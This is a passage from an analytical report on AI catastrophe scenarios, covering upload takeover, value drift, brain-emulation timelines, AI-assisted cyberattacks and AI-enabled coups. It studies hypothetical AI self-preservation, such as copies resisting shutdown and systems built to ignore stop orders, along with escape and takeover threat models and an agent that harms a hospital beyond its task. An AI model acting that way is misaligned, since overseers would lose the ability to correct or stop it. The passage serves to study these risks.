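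Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people who attacked would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies once it had built new hardware with the spoils of war. Its members might therefore regard the losses as no worse than the deletions of a normal working day, so the threat of retaliation would do little to deter them.

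Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier for one authority to dominate the world. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Fresh copies would regularly replace the old ones, so the regime's ideology would not fade as its founders aged.

But the same abilities could help uploads keep the peace. Two states that distrust each other often can't agree to give up a dangerous technology, because each fears that the other's inspectors are spies. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, running on software that both have checked. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their supervisors would regularly reset them to an earlier state, so they could report a violation but not take military secrets home. A government might admit these inspectors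 where it would refuse human ones. If the system were extended to every country, it could become a world authority that enforced either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

### What shared loyalty would cost

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of resources to achieve, more than Shulman had assumed. Values tend to be well integrated within a single animal's brain or a firm, but much less so across a larger group such as a species or a nation. If this is because loyalty is hard to maintain in large groups, uploads might face the same difficulty. A mind's values may not be stored in one place where an inspector could check them, and copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things.

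Preventing this would mean giving up some innovation. If an organisation used only short-lived copies of one central upload, anything a copy learned in a particular job would be lost unless someone could merge it back into the original. Hanson doubts this would be easy. An upload that was good at the average job might be much worse at each particular job than a specialist. Human minds are already well adapted to loyal teams, so he expects that adapting them further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

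He also thinks that property rights and contracts would provide most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. Before copying herself, the accountant could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such agreements would favour people who peacefully accept their terms, but they wouldn't require devotion to a group. If the benefits of shared values still outweighed the drawbacks, he would expect somewhat larger loyal groups than exist today, not one that covered the whole world.

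Shulman had already raised a problem with this kind of contract in the 2008 debate. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a better language appears, copies of a programmer called Bob can do the work more cheaply, and the Alices learn that their employer is about to shut them all down. The owners may lose their property if the Alices fight back, but if the Alices accept the shutdown, uploads are obedient enough for someone to use them to take over the world.

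The second half of this dilemma is unconvincing, because someone who would honour a contract even if it meant her death would not necessarily help her employer conquer other countries. But the first half is a serious problem for Hanson, because a promise one person made before being copied is weak evidence of what a million copies will do when they are about to die.

Hanson's objections are stronger against Shulman's claim about markets than against his claim about governments. They give good reasons to doubt that competition alone would produce a world-spanning superorganism. But a government that wanted loyal soldiers might accept less innovation to get them, and Hanson conceded that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project.

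### Competition that no upload wins

If no upload or group pulled ahead, people would face a different danger, which Bostrom described in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. An employer can't hire a human accountant's skills without the rest of the person, who may also love music and tell jokes at lunch. Salamon summarises the essay as describing a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the other parts of the mind. In that world, an accountant stripped of those other parts will replace the complete one if it costs less to run.

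*Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that minds forced to work to support themselves might outsource more and more of their thinking and become less distinct as individuals. In the long run they might not be conscious at all, if consciousness was not the most efficient way to do the work. The result could be an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it. Evolution produced the things people value, but it won't necessarily preserve them in new conditions.

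How much would be lost depends on which traits are useful. If happy minds work harder, competition will preserve happiness. Shulman adds that competition would push uploads to take risks with their own minds. If an alteration made workers more productive but risked insanity or a change of values, groups that refused it could fall behind and lose the means to survive.

Destructive competition differs from Bostrom's upload takeover because it can happen without anyone seizing power or wanting a bad result. Preventing it may require a single authority that can restrain everyone, which is almost the opposite of the safeguard against a takeover, keeping any one party from getting too far ahead. Shulman accordingly thought that superorganisms would increase the risk of a bad world ruler but reduce the risk from unrestrained competition.

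### How self-improvement could change a person's values

To become superintelligent, the uploaded chemist would probably have to alter her mind, not just run it faster. This would be difficult because brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Salamon compares them to badly organised computer code and warns that once someone starts editing them, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

Evolutionary search is one method that doesn't require understanding the brain. The chemist makes thousands of copies of herself with small random changes, gives them difficult problems, keeps the best performers and repeats the process with them. Most changes with a noticeable effect would probably be harmful, like most genetic mutations with a noticeable effect. But brains can be resilient enough that some people function well after surgeons remove half of the brain, so a long search might find improvements.

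The search would select copies that gave good answers, even if their values had changed. If a change made a copy better at mathematics but less compassionate, that copy would pass the test. After many rounds, the winning copy might be brilliant but no longer want what the chemist wanted, which is called value drift.

The chemist could limit value drift by leaving long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to work out how to protect its values in the next. Or she could stop when the copies were only slightly more intelligent than the best humans, and ask them to design a safe AI instead. Either plan would work only if everyone else with the technology was equally patient. If several groups were racing, the most careful one would probably lose, so value drift is a reason to put the technology under strict regulation or the control of a single organisation.

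The choice of volunteers could also increase the danger. The first scanning methods will probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers may be people willing to take a high risk of death. Evolutionary search would create many psychologically damaged copies, and only someone who wasn't horrified by this would run it on themselves. The people most likely to transcend would therefore be unusually comfortable with risk and with harming copies of themselves, although the task requires caution. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died would reduce the selection for risk-taking, but not the selection for willingness to harm copies.

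An upload that changed in this way would have started with human values and might lose only some of them. The resulting world might be much worse than it could have been but much better than extinction. People who worry about newly designed superintelligence, by contrast, often expect either an excellent future if its developers get its goals right or everyone's death if they get them wrong.

The harm would depend on how the upload's values changed. Suppose the chemist cared equally about friendship and knowledge, but the modified upload cares twice as much about knowledge as about friendship. With enough resources, it could provide nearly as much of both as anyone could want, so the change might hardly matter. If it stopped caring about friendship altogether, it would have no reason to provide any, however many resources it had.

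Human values also include some terrible ones. A machine designed to make paperclips would be indifferent to suffering, but a modified upload might lose its compassion and still enjoy cruelty or domination. It could then create a world worse than extinction. Starting from a human mind makes partial success more likely, but it may also make the worst outcomes more likely.

### A coup that can become a flawed superintelligence

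By the intent test, a takeover soon after uploading resembles a coup, because no one has made a programming error and the upload is pursuing the chemist's own ambition. After heavy modification, the upload may instead resemble a flawed superintelligence, because it competently pursues goals that neither she nor the engineers chose. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the original chemist would approve of the upload's actions if she knew all the facts. The answer may be unclear in intermediate cases, since people's values also change without brain editing, and an old dictator might have horrified his younger self.

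The mechanism is less distinctive. An ordinary coup needs soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse to take part. An upload could use copies of itself instead, but a human leader could likewise use obedient AI systems. Newly designed AI also shares the upload's speed and its ability to copy and improve itself. Salamon adds that uploads might soon design such an AI, because if human researchers can do it, faster ones can do it sooner. In that case, the upload would be only an early step in a takeover by some other system.

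The best argument for a separate category is that people can be screened before they are uploaded, whereas a newly designed AI has no earlier human life to examine. Those deciding whether to scan someone can look at how she has treated others when she had power over them, and refuse. Shulman recommends carefully choosing, testing and training the first uploads, in the hope that benevolent ones would shape the rest. This safeguard works best early on, because a good character is less reassuring once an upload has rewritten much of its mind.

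Other safeguards come from ordinary computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could stop others from stealing time on their processors, but more likely to destabilise international politics if they couldn't. They think open research would make emulation safer if computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they weren't.

Openness would make it harder for one ambitious group to get far ahead, but it would let more people alter uploads carelessly. Strict control by one organisation would allow slow and careful modification, but it would also put a decisive advantage within that organisation's reach. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse, which suggests that Bostrom's entry combines two failure modes: a person who wants to rule the world, and a mind that changes into something nobody wanted.

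The severity test supports the same conclusion. Dictators eventually die and their successors often change course, whereas an upload could restore itself from a backup and rule indefinitely. This distinguishes takeover by an upload from a coup by a mortal leader, but not from takeover by a superintelligent machine. Takeover by an upload is distinctive mainly in its early stage, when the outcome depends on one person's character and other people can still decide whether to upload them. The case for a separate category weakens as the upload changes itself.

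### Whether it matters if the upload is conscious

Consciousness makes no difference to the danger of a takeover. A program that reasoned and acted exactly as an ambitious person would, but felt nothing, would be just as hard to stop. Shulman's argument applies whether or not emulations have mental states, because it depends only on what they do.

Whether uploads are conscious could make a great difference to what is lost in a takeover. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says the biggest risk is that they might not be. If conscious uploads replaced humanity, their lives might still be worth living, even under a selfish ruler. If the uploads were unconscious, no one would be left to enjoy anything. But if the ruler was the only upload and everyone else survived as biological humans, the main harm would be the loss of their freedom, whether or not the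 ruler was conscious.

Consciousness could also make some of the harms worse. If uploads can suffer, the damaged copies from an evolutionary search would be victims even if the search never produced a superintelligence. A superorganism that created and deleted billions of short-lived workers might be doing something terrible, or something no more serious than closing a program, depending on whether the workers were conscious.

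According to some theories, consciousness comes from the way parts of the brain interact. If so, a faithful emulation would probably be conscious. The science is unsettled, and asking the upload would not settle it, because an accurate copy of the chemist would say she was conscious whether or not she was.

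## Whether uploads could come before superintelligent AI

The upload takeover that Bostrom described in 2002 can begin only if someone builds an upload before anyone builds AI of human ability or better. Neither technology existed at the time. Since then, researchers have mapped a fruit fly's whole brain and built working models from the map, but AI has advanced much faster.

### What an emulation needs

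In 2008 Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg published a technical plan, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the roadmap identifies three requirements: a scanner that can image the brain's structure in enough detail, a way to turn the scan into a working model of the neurons, and a computer powerful enough to run the model. A scan alone would show how the neurons are connected but not what each one does.

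The roadmap also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would not be an upload of the writer. If someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

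Nobody knows how much detail an emulation must include. A model of each neuron and its connections may be enough, or the emulation may have to model individual molecules, which would take far more computing power.

### Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive by generating 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, his program randomly chose how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, how much a project can spend on them (between a million and a billion dollars), and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

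arrival date = the latest of (computers ready, scanning ready, neuroscience ready)

If computers were ready in 2045, scanners in 2038 and neuroscience in 2060, for example, the first emulation would run in 2060.

The simulation gave emulation a 25% chance of arriving by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080, assuming it ever arrives. The chance before 2040 was 2.4%. In a fifth of the simulated futures, computers never became good enough. Sandberg warned that the results should be treated with great caution because they mostly combine his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical data on computers, the 50% date moved to 2059 and the chance before 2040 rose to 10%.

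Which part arrives last also affects how dangerous uploads would be. In 56% of the futures, computers came last. Society would then have plenty of warning, because researchers would emulate small animals first and could run only a few human uploads at the beginning. In 35%, neuroscience came last. A breakthrough could then come suddenly, after decades of apparent failure, when hardware was already cheap enough to run enormous numbers of uploads or very fast ones. Bostrom's scenario, in which one upload leaves everybody else behind, is then much easier to imagine.

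### What has changed since 2008

Zanichelli and colleagues report large advances in recording neural activity, mapping neurons and simulating nervous systems. Researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, where similar methods once captured a few thousand. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

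Computers can run networks as large as a human brain. One project used about 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the researchers estimated the wiring from coarse brain scans, so the network did not copy anyone's mind.

The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), concludes that the main barrier is now experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. No one has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* concludes that a human simulation is likely a few decades away.

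### The fruit fly

To map a brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Correcting it took 33 person-years.

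Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from this map the same year. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical properties, and the strength of a connection comes almost directly from the map:

strength = *W* × number of synapses × (+1 if the sending neuron excites others, −1 if it inhibits them)

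The team had to fit only one number, *W*, which is the same for every connection. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, were then correct. The model had no body, so the predictions were about which neurons would fire and what behaviour should follow.

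In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body that could walk to food, groom itself and eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioural accuracy. That figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier tests, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the simulated fly behaves.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The brain model sends a few commands, such as turn or walk forward, and the legs are moved by separate programs that imitate real flies. The team compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team set the links between brain and body by hand. The simulated visual system has little effect on what the fly does, and learning, hunger and hormones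 are largely missing.

In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented another map, which covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains 166,691 neurons, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Because the nerve cord carries commands to the body, a model that includes it can control simulated legs more directly. People on social media soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency.

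Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not simulate the full path from the senses through the brain to the muscles. The developer of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Some developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the wiring.

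Mineault's more basic point is that a connectome counts the synapses between two neurons but leaves out much of what a simulation needs, including the strength of each synapse, how much current passes through it, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu's team filled these gaps by assuming all neurons are alike, an assumption that works surprisingly well for modeling feeding but is certainly false.

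In an experiment from October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues put a model of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into a simulated body without training it (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). Two fixed rules linked the senses to the brain and the brain to the legs. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 sources of odour behind walls and reached 95% of them on average. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number belonging to each neuron, the flies reached 18%, so their success depended on the specific wiring.

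In tests outside the body, only seven of the fifteen pathways met the standards the team had set in advance. The escape signal did not reach the jump muscle's neuron because in a real fly it travels partly through an electrical junction that the map doesn't include. Smells activated 68% of the cells in a part of the brain involved in learning, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

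These models test how flies in general behave. Nobody has shown that any of them preserves what the scanned fly had learned, which an upload would have to do. Mineault adds that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines much of what their brains do, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. Success with flies is therefore encouraging for brain modelling but weaker evidence that anyone could copy a particular person.

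Slow progress on emulating the roundworm *C. elegans* is a further reason for caution. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the best model of the worm can reproduce basic movements but can't learn, and researchers still can't emulate the worm faithfully.

### From a fly to a person

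A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 620,000 times as many as the first fly map. If each neuron took as much proofreading as a fly's, correcting a human map without further automation would take about 20 million person-years. This estimate is too low, because human neurons are larger and more complicated. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, compared with 19 minutes in the fly. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years of 2,000 hours each. In the original release of that cubic millimetre, 104 of about 16,000 cells were fully corrected.

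AI will greatly reduce the human work of correcting errors in brain maps, but until it does, this proofreading accounts for most of the cost of mapping even a mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion.

Even with automation, the brain would still have to be physically scanned. At current speeds, scanning one human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Newer methods, which swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses, might reduce this to about 16,000 microscopes running for a year. The images would take up around two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

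Checking the result may be the hardest part. In a worm or a young zebrafish, researchers can record much of the brain's activity and compare it with the model, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible. Engineers would therefore have to infer how a person's neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned from animals and small tissue samples. If the rules were slightly wrong, they might find out only when the upload started to change.

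### The race with AI

AI development doesn't depend on any of this. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Cotra's naive extrapolation of recent progress implied superintelligence within a year. Even if it took ten times as long, it would arrive by the end of 2036. In Sandberg's simulation, emulation had almost no chance of arriving by then.

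Faster AI progress also speeds up emulation, which makes Sandberg's dates less reliable. Researchers already use AI to trace neurons, and it could help them design experiments and microscopes. But this help is unlikely to make uploads arrive before superintelligent AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that working out the rules by which neurons learn would require AI close to human ability. If so, uploads would depend on advances in the same technology they would have to precede.

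Uploads could still come first if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI-driven cyberattacks, drone wars and mass unemployment in the late 2030s lead governments to ban models more advanced than those of 2030. The ban doesn't cover brain emulation, so research on it continues, and by 2080 emulation looks like the best route to human-level AI. The scenario is only an illustration, but something like it is probably the most plausible way for uploads to come first. A government that wanted to prevent an upload takeover would need a ban on superintelligence to cover brain emulation too.

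### What is left if AI comes first

A superintelligence that served people's interests might help them build uploads fairly quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that this would take at least about a year, or six months if almost everything worked the first time. However fast the superintelligence could think, the physical steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing the tissue takes several weeks. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would also want to test the whole process on mice, and perhaps monkeys, before scanning a person.

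By then, uploads would be competing with AI models that need far less hardware. Running one upload would take about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads. Engineers might find ways to compress an upload, but they could also keep improving AI, without having to preserve a particular person's memories or the brain's inefficiencies.

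Andregg is more optimistic and expects uploads to "keep up with AI" because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. The comparison is misleading because an emulation needs thousands of chips working together. In the reference design, all the chips must exchange results for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At ten times human speed, they would have ten microseconds for each step, but the calculations alone would take about eleven.

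If these estimates are roughly right, an upload could take over only by controlling a more capable AI, which a biological human could also try to do. Uploading might still matter afterwards, because a dictator who already ruled through obedient AI could use it to avoid death and prolong their rule. If the first superintelligence had faulty goals and took control, people might never get to build uploads.

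The upload scenario was worth listing separately in 2002, when it was unclear whether uploads or superintelligent AI would come first. As of 2026, uploads would come first only if there were a long pause in AI development or an unexpected breakthrough in neuroscience. Either is possible, but the scenario now seems much too unlikely to rank first among the shrieks.

### Would emulation first be safer?

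Some researchers have argued that people should try to build emulations before newly designed AI. Eckersley and Sandberg prefer that emulation arrive early, while processors are slow, which is one reason to hurry. They also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. Many people's scans would then be ready when emulation worked, so the first uploads would be a larger and more varied group. Eckersley and Sandberg consider this prediction weaker than the one about processors.

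Sandberg's simulation supports part of their reasoning, since he noted that if scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for many uploads. A more varied population makes it harder for one person to dominate. But the simulation also suggests that if scans accumulate while neuroscience lags, the breakthrough may come suddenly, with enough spare hardware to run a vast number of uploads at once. That would leave everyone else less time to respond.

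In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares emulation with newly designed AI and brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying anyone's mind. He agrees with Bostrom (2014) that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than newly designed AI, and so harder to align, but would lack the compassion and other values that an upload inherits.

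Bostrom gave two reasons against pursuing emulation first. Research on emulation might lead to brain-inspired AI, because knowing how neurons compute could let someone build a capable system long before anyone could copy a person. Emulation would also add a second dangerous transition, because newly designed AI would eventually surpass uploads, and humanity would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then of superintelligent AI.

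Eth answers that uploads could make the second transition safer. They might think faster than biological researchers, and people could choose intelligent, ethical volunteers to upload. Psychologists already know something about recognising antisocial traits in humans, while a newly designed AI might be unlike any mind they have studied. He also expects an upload to improve itself more slowly than a newly designed AI, which would give people more time to stop it.

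Whether this is enough depends on the size of each risk. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if newly designed AI comes first, *e* the risk from the arrival of uploads, and *b* the later risk from AI that uploads help to build. Emulation first is safer if:

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) < *a*

Suppose *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%. The uploads would then have to reduce the later risk to below about 16% to lower the total risk. Spillover could push the total above 20% even if the uploads made newly designed AI perfectly safe. For example, if an attempt at emulation had a 50% chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead, and that AI carried a 40% risk, the total would be at least 22.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how heavily Eth's case depends on avoiding brain-inspired AI. He accepts this and recommends developing tiny probes that could record activity inside living brains,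 since he thinks emulation needs them more than brain-inspired AI does.

The argument that emulation research does net harm starts from the same problem. A project that fully solved emulation might be very valuable, but one that solved only half of it could give AI developers powerful ideas from the brain without producing a trustworthy upload. Research usually advances in partial steps, some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, and a large project would struggle to keep its discoveries secret. Eon's plans offer some support for this argument, since one benefit of emulation that Andregg lists is discovering the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented. Mapping the brain's connections may be less risky than working out how it learns, because a map alone does not reveal the learning rules.

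This danger has probably shrunk as AI has improved without much help from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But AI progress has also weakened the case for emulation. Eth wrote in 2017 that programmers would have to specify values such as fairness and happiness for a newly designed AI, whereas today's models learn much about these values from text. Eth also relied on estimates that uploads could think a thousand times faster than people, which looks doubtful if the limit is closer to five times human speed.

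Bradley and Saad raise an ethical objection that would apply even if emulation were safe for everyone else. In their story, a company builds an emulation called Emma by combining the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To test her values, it tricks her into believing she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, alters her mind and tests her again. The company also uses stress and fear to suppress her unwanted thoughts.

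If Emma is conscious, this treatment would be a grave wrong, but it closely resembles the tests and resets that Shulman proposed for making uploads trustworthy. Without them, a company might release a dangerous mind, but using them might mean abusing a mind that had done nothing wrong. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay such systems until they have resolved this problem, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

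They make the same argument about advanced AI models that merit moral consideration, so the argument doesn't automatically favour newly designed AI over emulation. It is harder to dismiss for emulations, though, because there is a stronger case that an accurate copy of a human brain would be conscious than that a language model is. Uploads seem easier to trust because they resemble humans, but that resemblance also makes it harder to justify testing whether they are trustworthy.

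## Misuse, and the cases that fall between the categories

Most people who want to do harm with AI need neither a superintelligence nor an upload. In ordinary misuse, a person has a harmful aim and an AI system reduces the skill, money or time needed to achieve it. A blackmailer who can't program might have a model write the software that locks a victim's files. A fraudster who already writes convincing letters might have it write ten thousand more in a morning. Grey and Segerie point out that the system may work exactly as its designers intended in such cases. They worry mainly that one determined person with AI might manage what used to take a team of experts.

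### Official warnings in late 2026

The clearest change officials have reported is in cybercrime. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the country might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were already fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

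Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated tools, which security teams had built to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit old weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the agency similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

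The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's warning is good evidence that such campaigns are happening, but it is little evidence of how much harm they have done, because the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

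The title of the FBI's warning is misleading to anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence, because the FBI uses the phrase for ordinary AI tools. It does so because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

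ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also describes how hard it is to withdraw a tool after release. ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing defences, came out in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. But a search of web records found 8,427 installations exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers and security teams.

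So far, the warnings support the claim that AI makes attacks easier more strongly than the claim that it makes new kinds of attack possible, though the second effect would matter more for a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed the evidence on biological weapons available in 2025. Two studies from 2024 had found that people planning an attack did no significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone, but developers' later tests had begun to find an advantage. Most people would still have lacked the necessary laboratory skills and equipment.

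### Two questions and five cases

To help separate misuse from other AI catastrophes, we can ask whether a human intends the harm and whether the AI system pursues aims of its own.

The second question is vague without an account of what makes an aim the system's own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's distinction between static and dynamic alignment helps here. A system is statically aligned with a person if its goals match that person's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals would still match after the person changed their mind. This suggests checking whether the system would stop if the person who gave the order sincerely called it off. If it would continue, the aim has become its own, regardless of where it came from.

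| | The AI would stop if its user called it off | The AI pursues aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A human intends the harm** | A criminal with an obedient model; a ruler with an obedient superintelligence | Someone who deliberately gives an autonomous system a destructive goal; an uploaded dictator |
| **No human intends the harm** | Ordinary mistakes and structural harms | A careful laboratory whose system has learned the wrong goal |

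The criminal and the careful laboratory are the easiest cases to classify. The criminal is misusing the model, since he wants the money and the model stops when he does. The laboratory has a misalignment problem. Everyone there wants a helpful system and has checked the instructions, but training has produced a different goal, as it did when a game-playing program learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

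Even the criminal's case can be mixed. Suppose he tells an agent to copy a hospital's records, and it also shuts down the computers on the wards to hide the theft. He intended the theft but may not have wanted the shutdown.

A case in which someone gives an autonomous system a destructive goal is harder to classify, because its classification can change over time. On the day he starts it, the system does what he wants. A week later he is horrified and orders it to stop. If he designed it to ignore such orders, nobody intends the catastrophe any longer. He is as guilty as before, but the police can't end the danger by arresting him or persuading him to give up. The case began as misuse but now needs the same safeguards as a system that learned its goal by accident.

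An uploaded dictator is hard to place on the grid because both questions are about the same mind. The upload is software with aims of its own, so the answer to the second question is yes. If the upload also counts as a human being, the answer to the first is yes too, but only because the grid has counted one intention twice. Asking whether the system would stop if its user changed his mind doesn't help, since an upload has no separate user. Value drift would move the case towards the laboratory's corner of the grid.

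The ruler may sincerely believe that his rule will benefit everyone, as many dictators have. If misuse required a wish to hurt people, he would not be misusing anything. It seems better to ask whether he intends the outcome that other people have reason to object to, even if he doesn't consider it harmful. He intends to hold power that nobody can take away from him, so he belongs with the criminal rather than the laboratory, which never intended its system to escape control.

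A government can also create a danger on purpose without intending the disaster. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a state might gain an advantage by deliberately making its weapons risky, because rivals are more cautious about a threat that nobody fully controls. A modern version would be a state that gave an AI system control of nuclear retaliation and told its enemies. If a malfunction then started a war, the war would be hard to classify as intended or unintended, because the state had chosen the risk without wanting the war.

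### Rule by a small group

The largest misuse of AI could come from a few people with an obedient superintelligence. Bostrom's 2002 list includes a stable, repressive world government that enforces a mistaken creed, but such a regime does not have to involve AI.

Bostrom suggested that a small group might create such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the system arrived suddenly and was powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the system's owners or designers. He added that whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on those values. A group with generous values might produce a good world without giving anyone else a say in it.

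Bostrom's crunches include a similar regime, in which a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world and permanently stops technological progress. He thought advanced surveillance or mind control might protect such a government from rebellion. The two entries differ in what the rulers do with technology once they control the world, but both require the rulers to gain that control first, and Bostrom says little about how they would.

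*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) supplies many of the missing steps. It starts from the fact that seizing power has always required other people's cooperation. A general can't occupy a capital alone, and a president who ignores the constitution needs officials to carry out illegal orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow, but soldiers from an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the soldiers' work, a coup could no longer fail because soldiers refused orders.

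Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could replace this cooperation. In the most open of these, a head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Each step might look like modernisation, but by the time he gave an illegal order, the people who could have disobeyed it would have lost their jobs.

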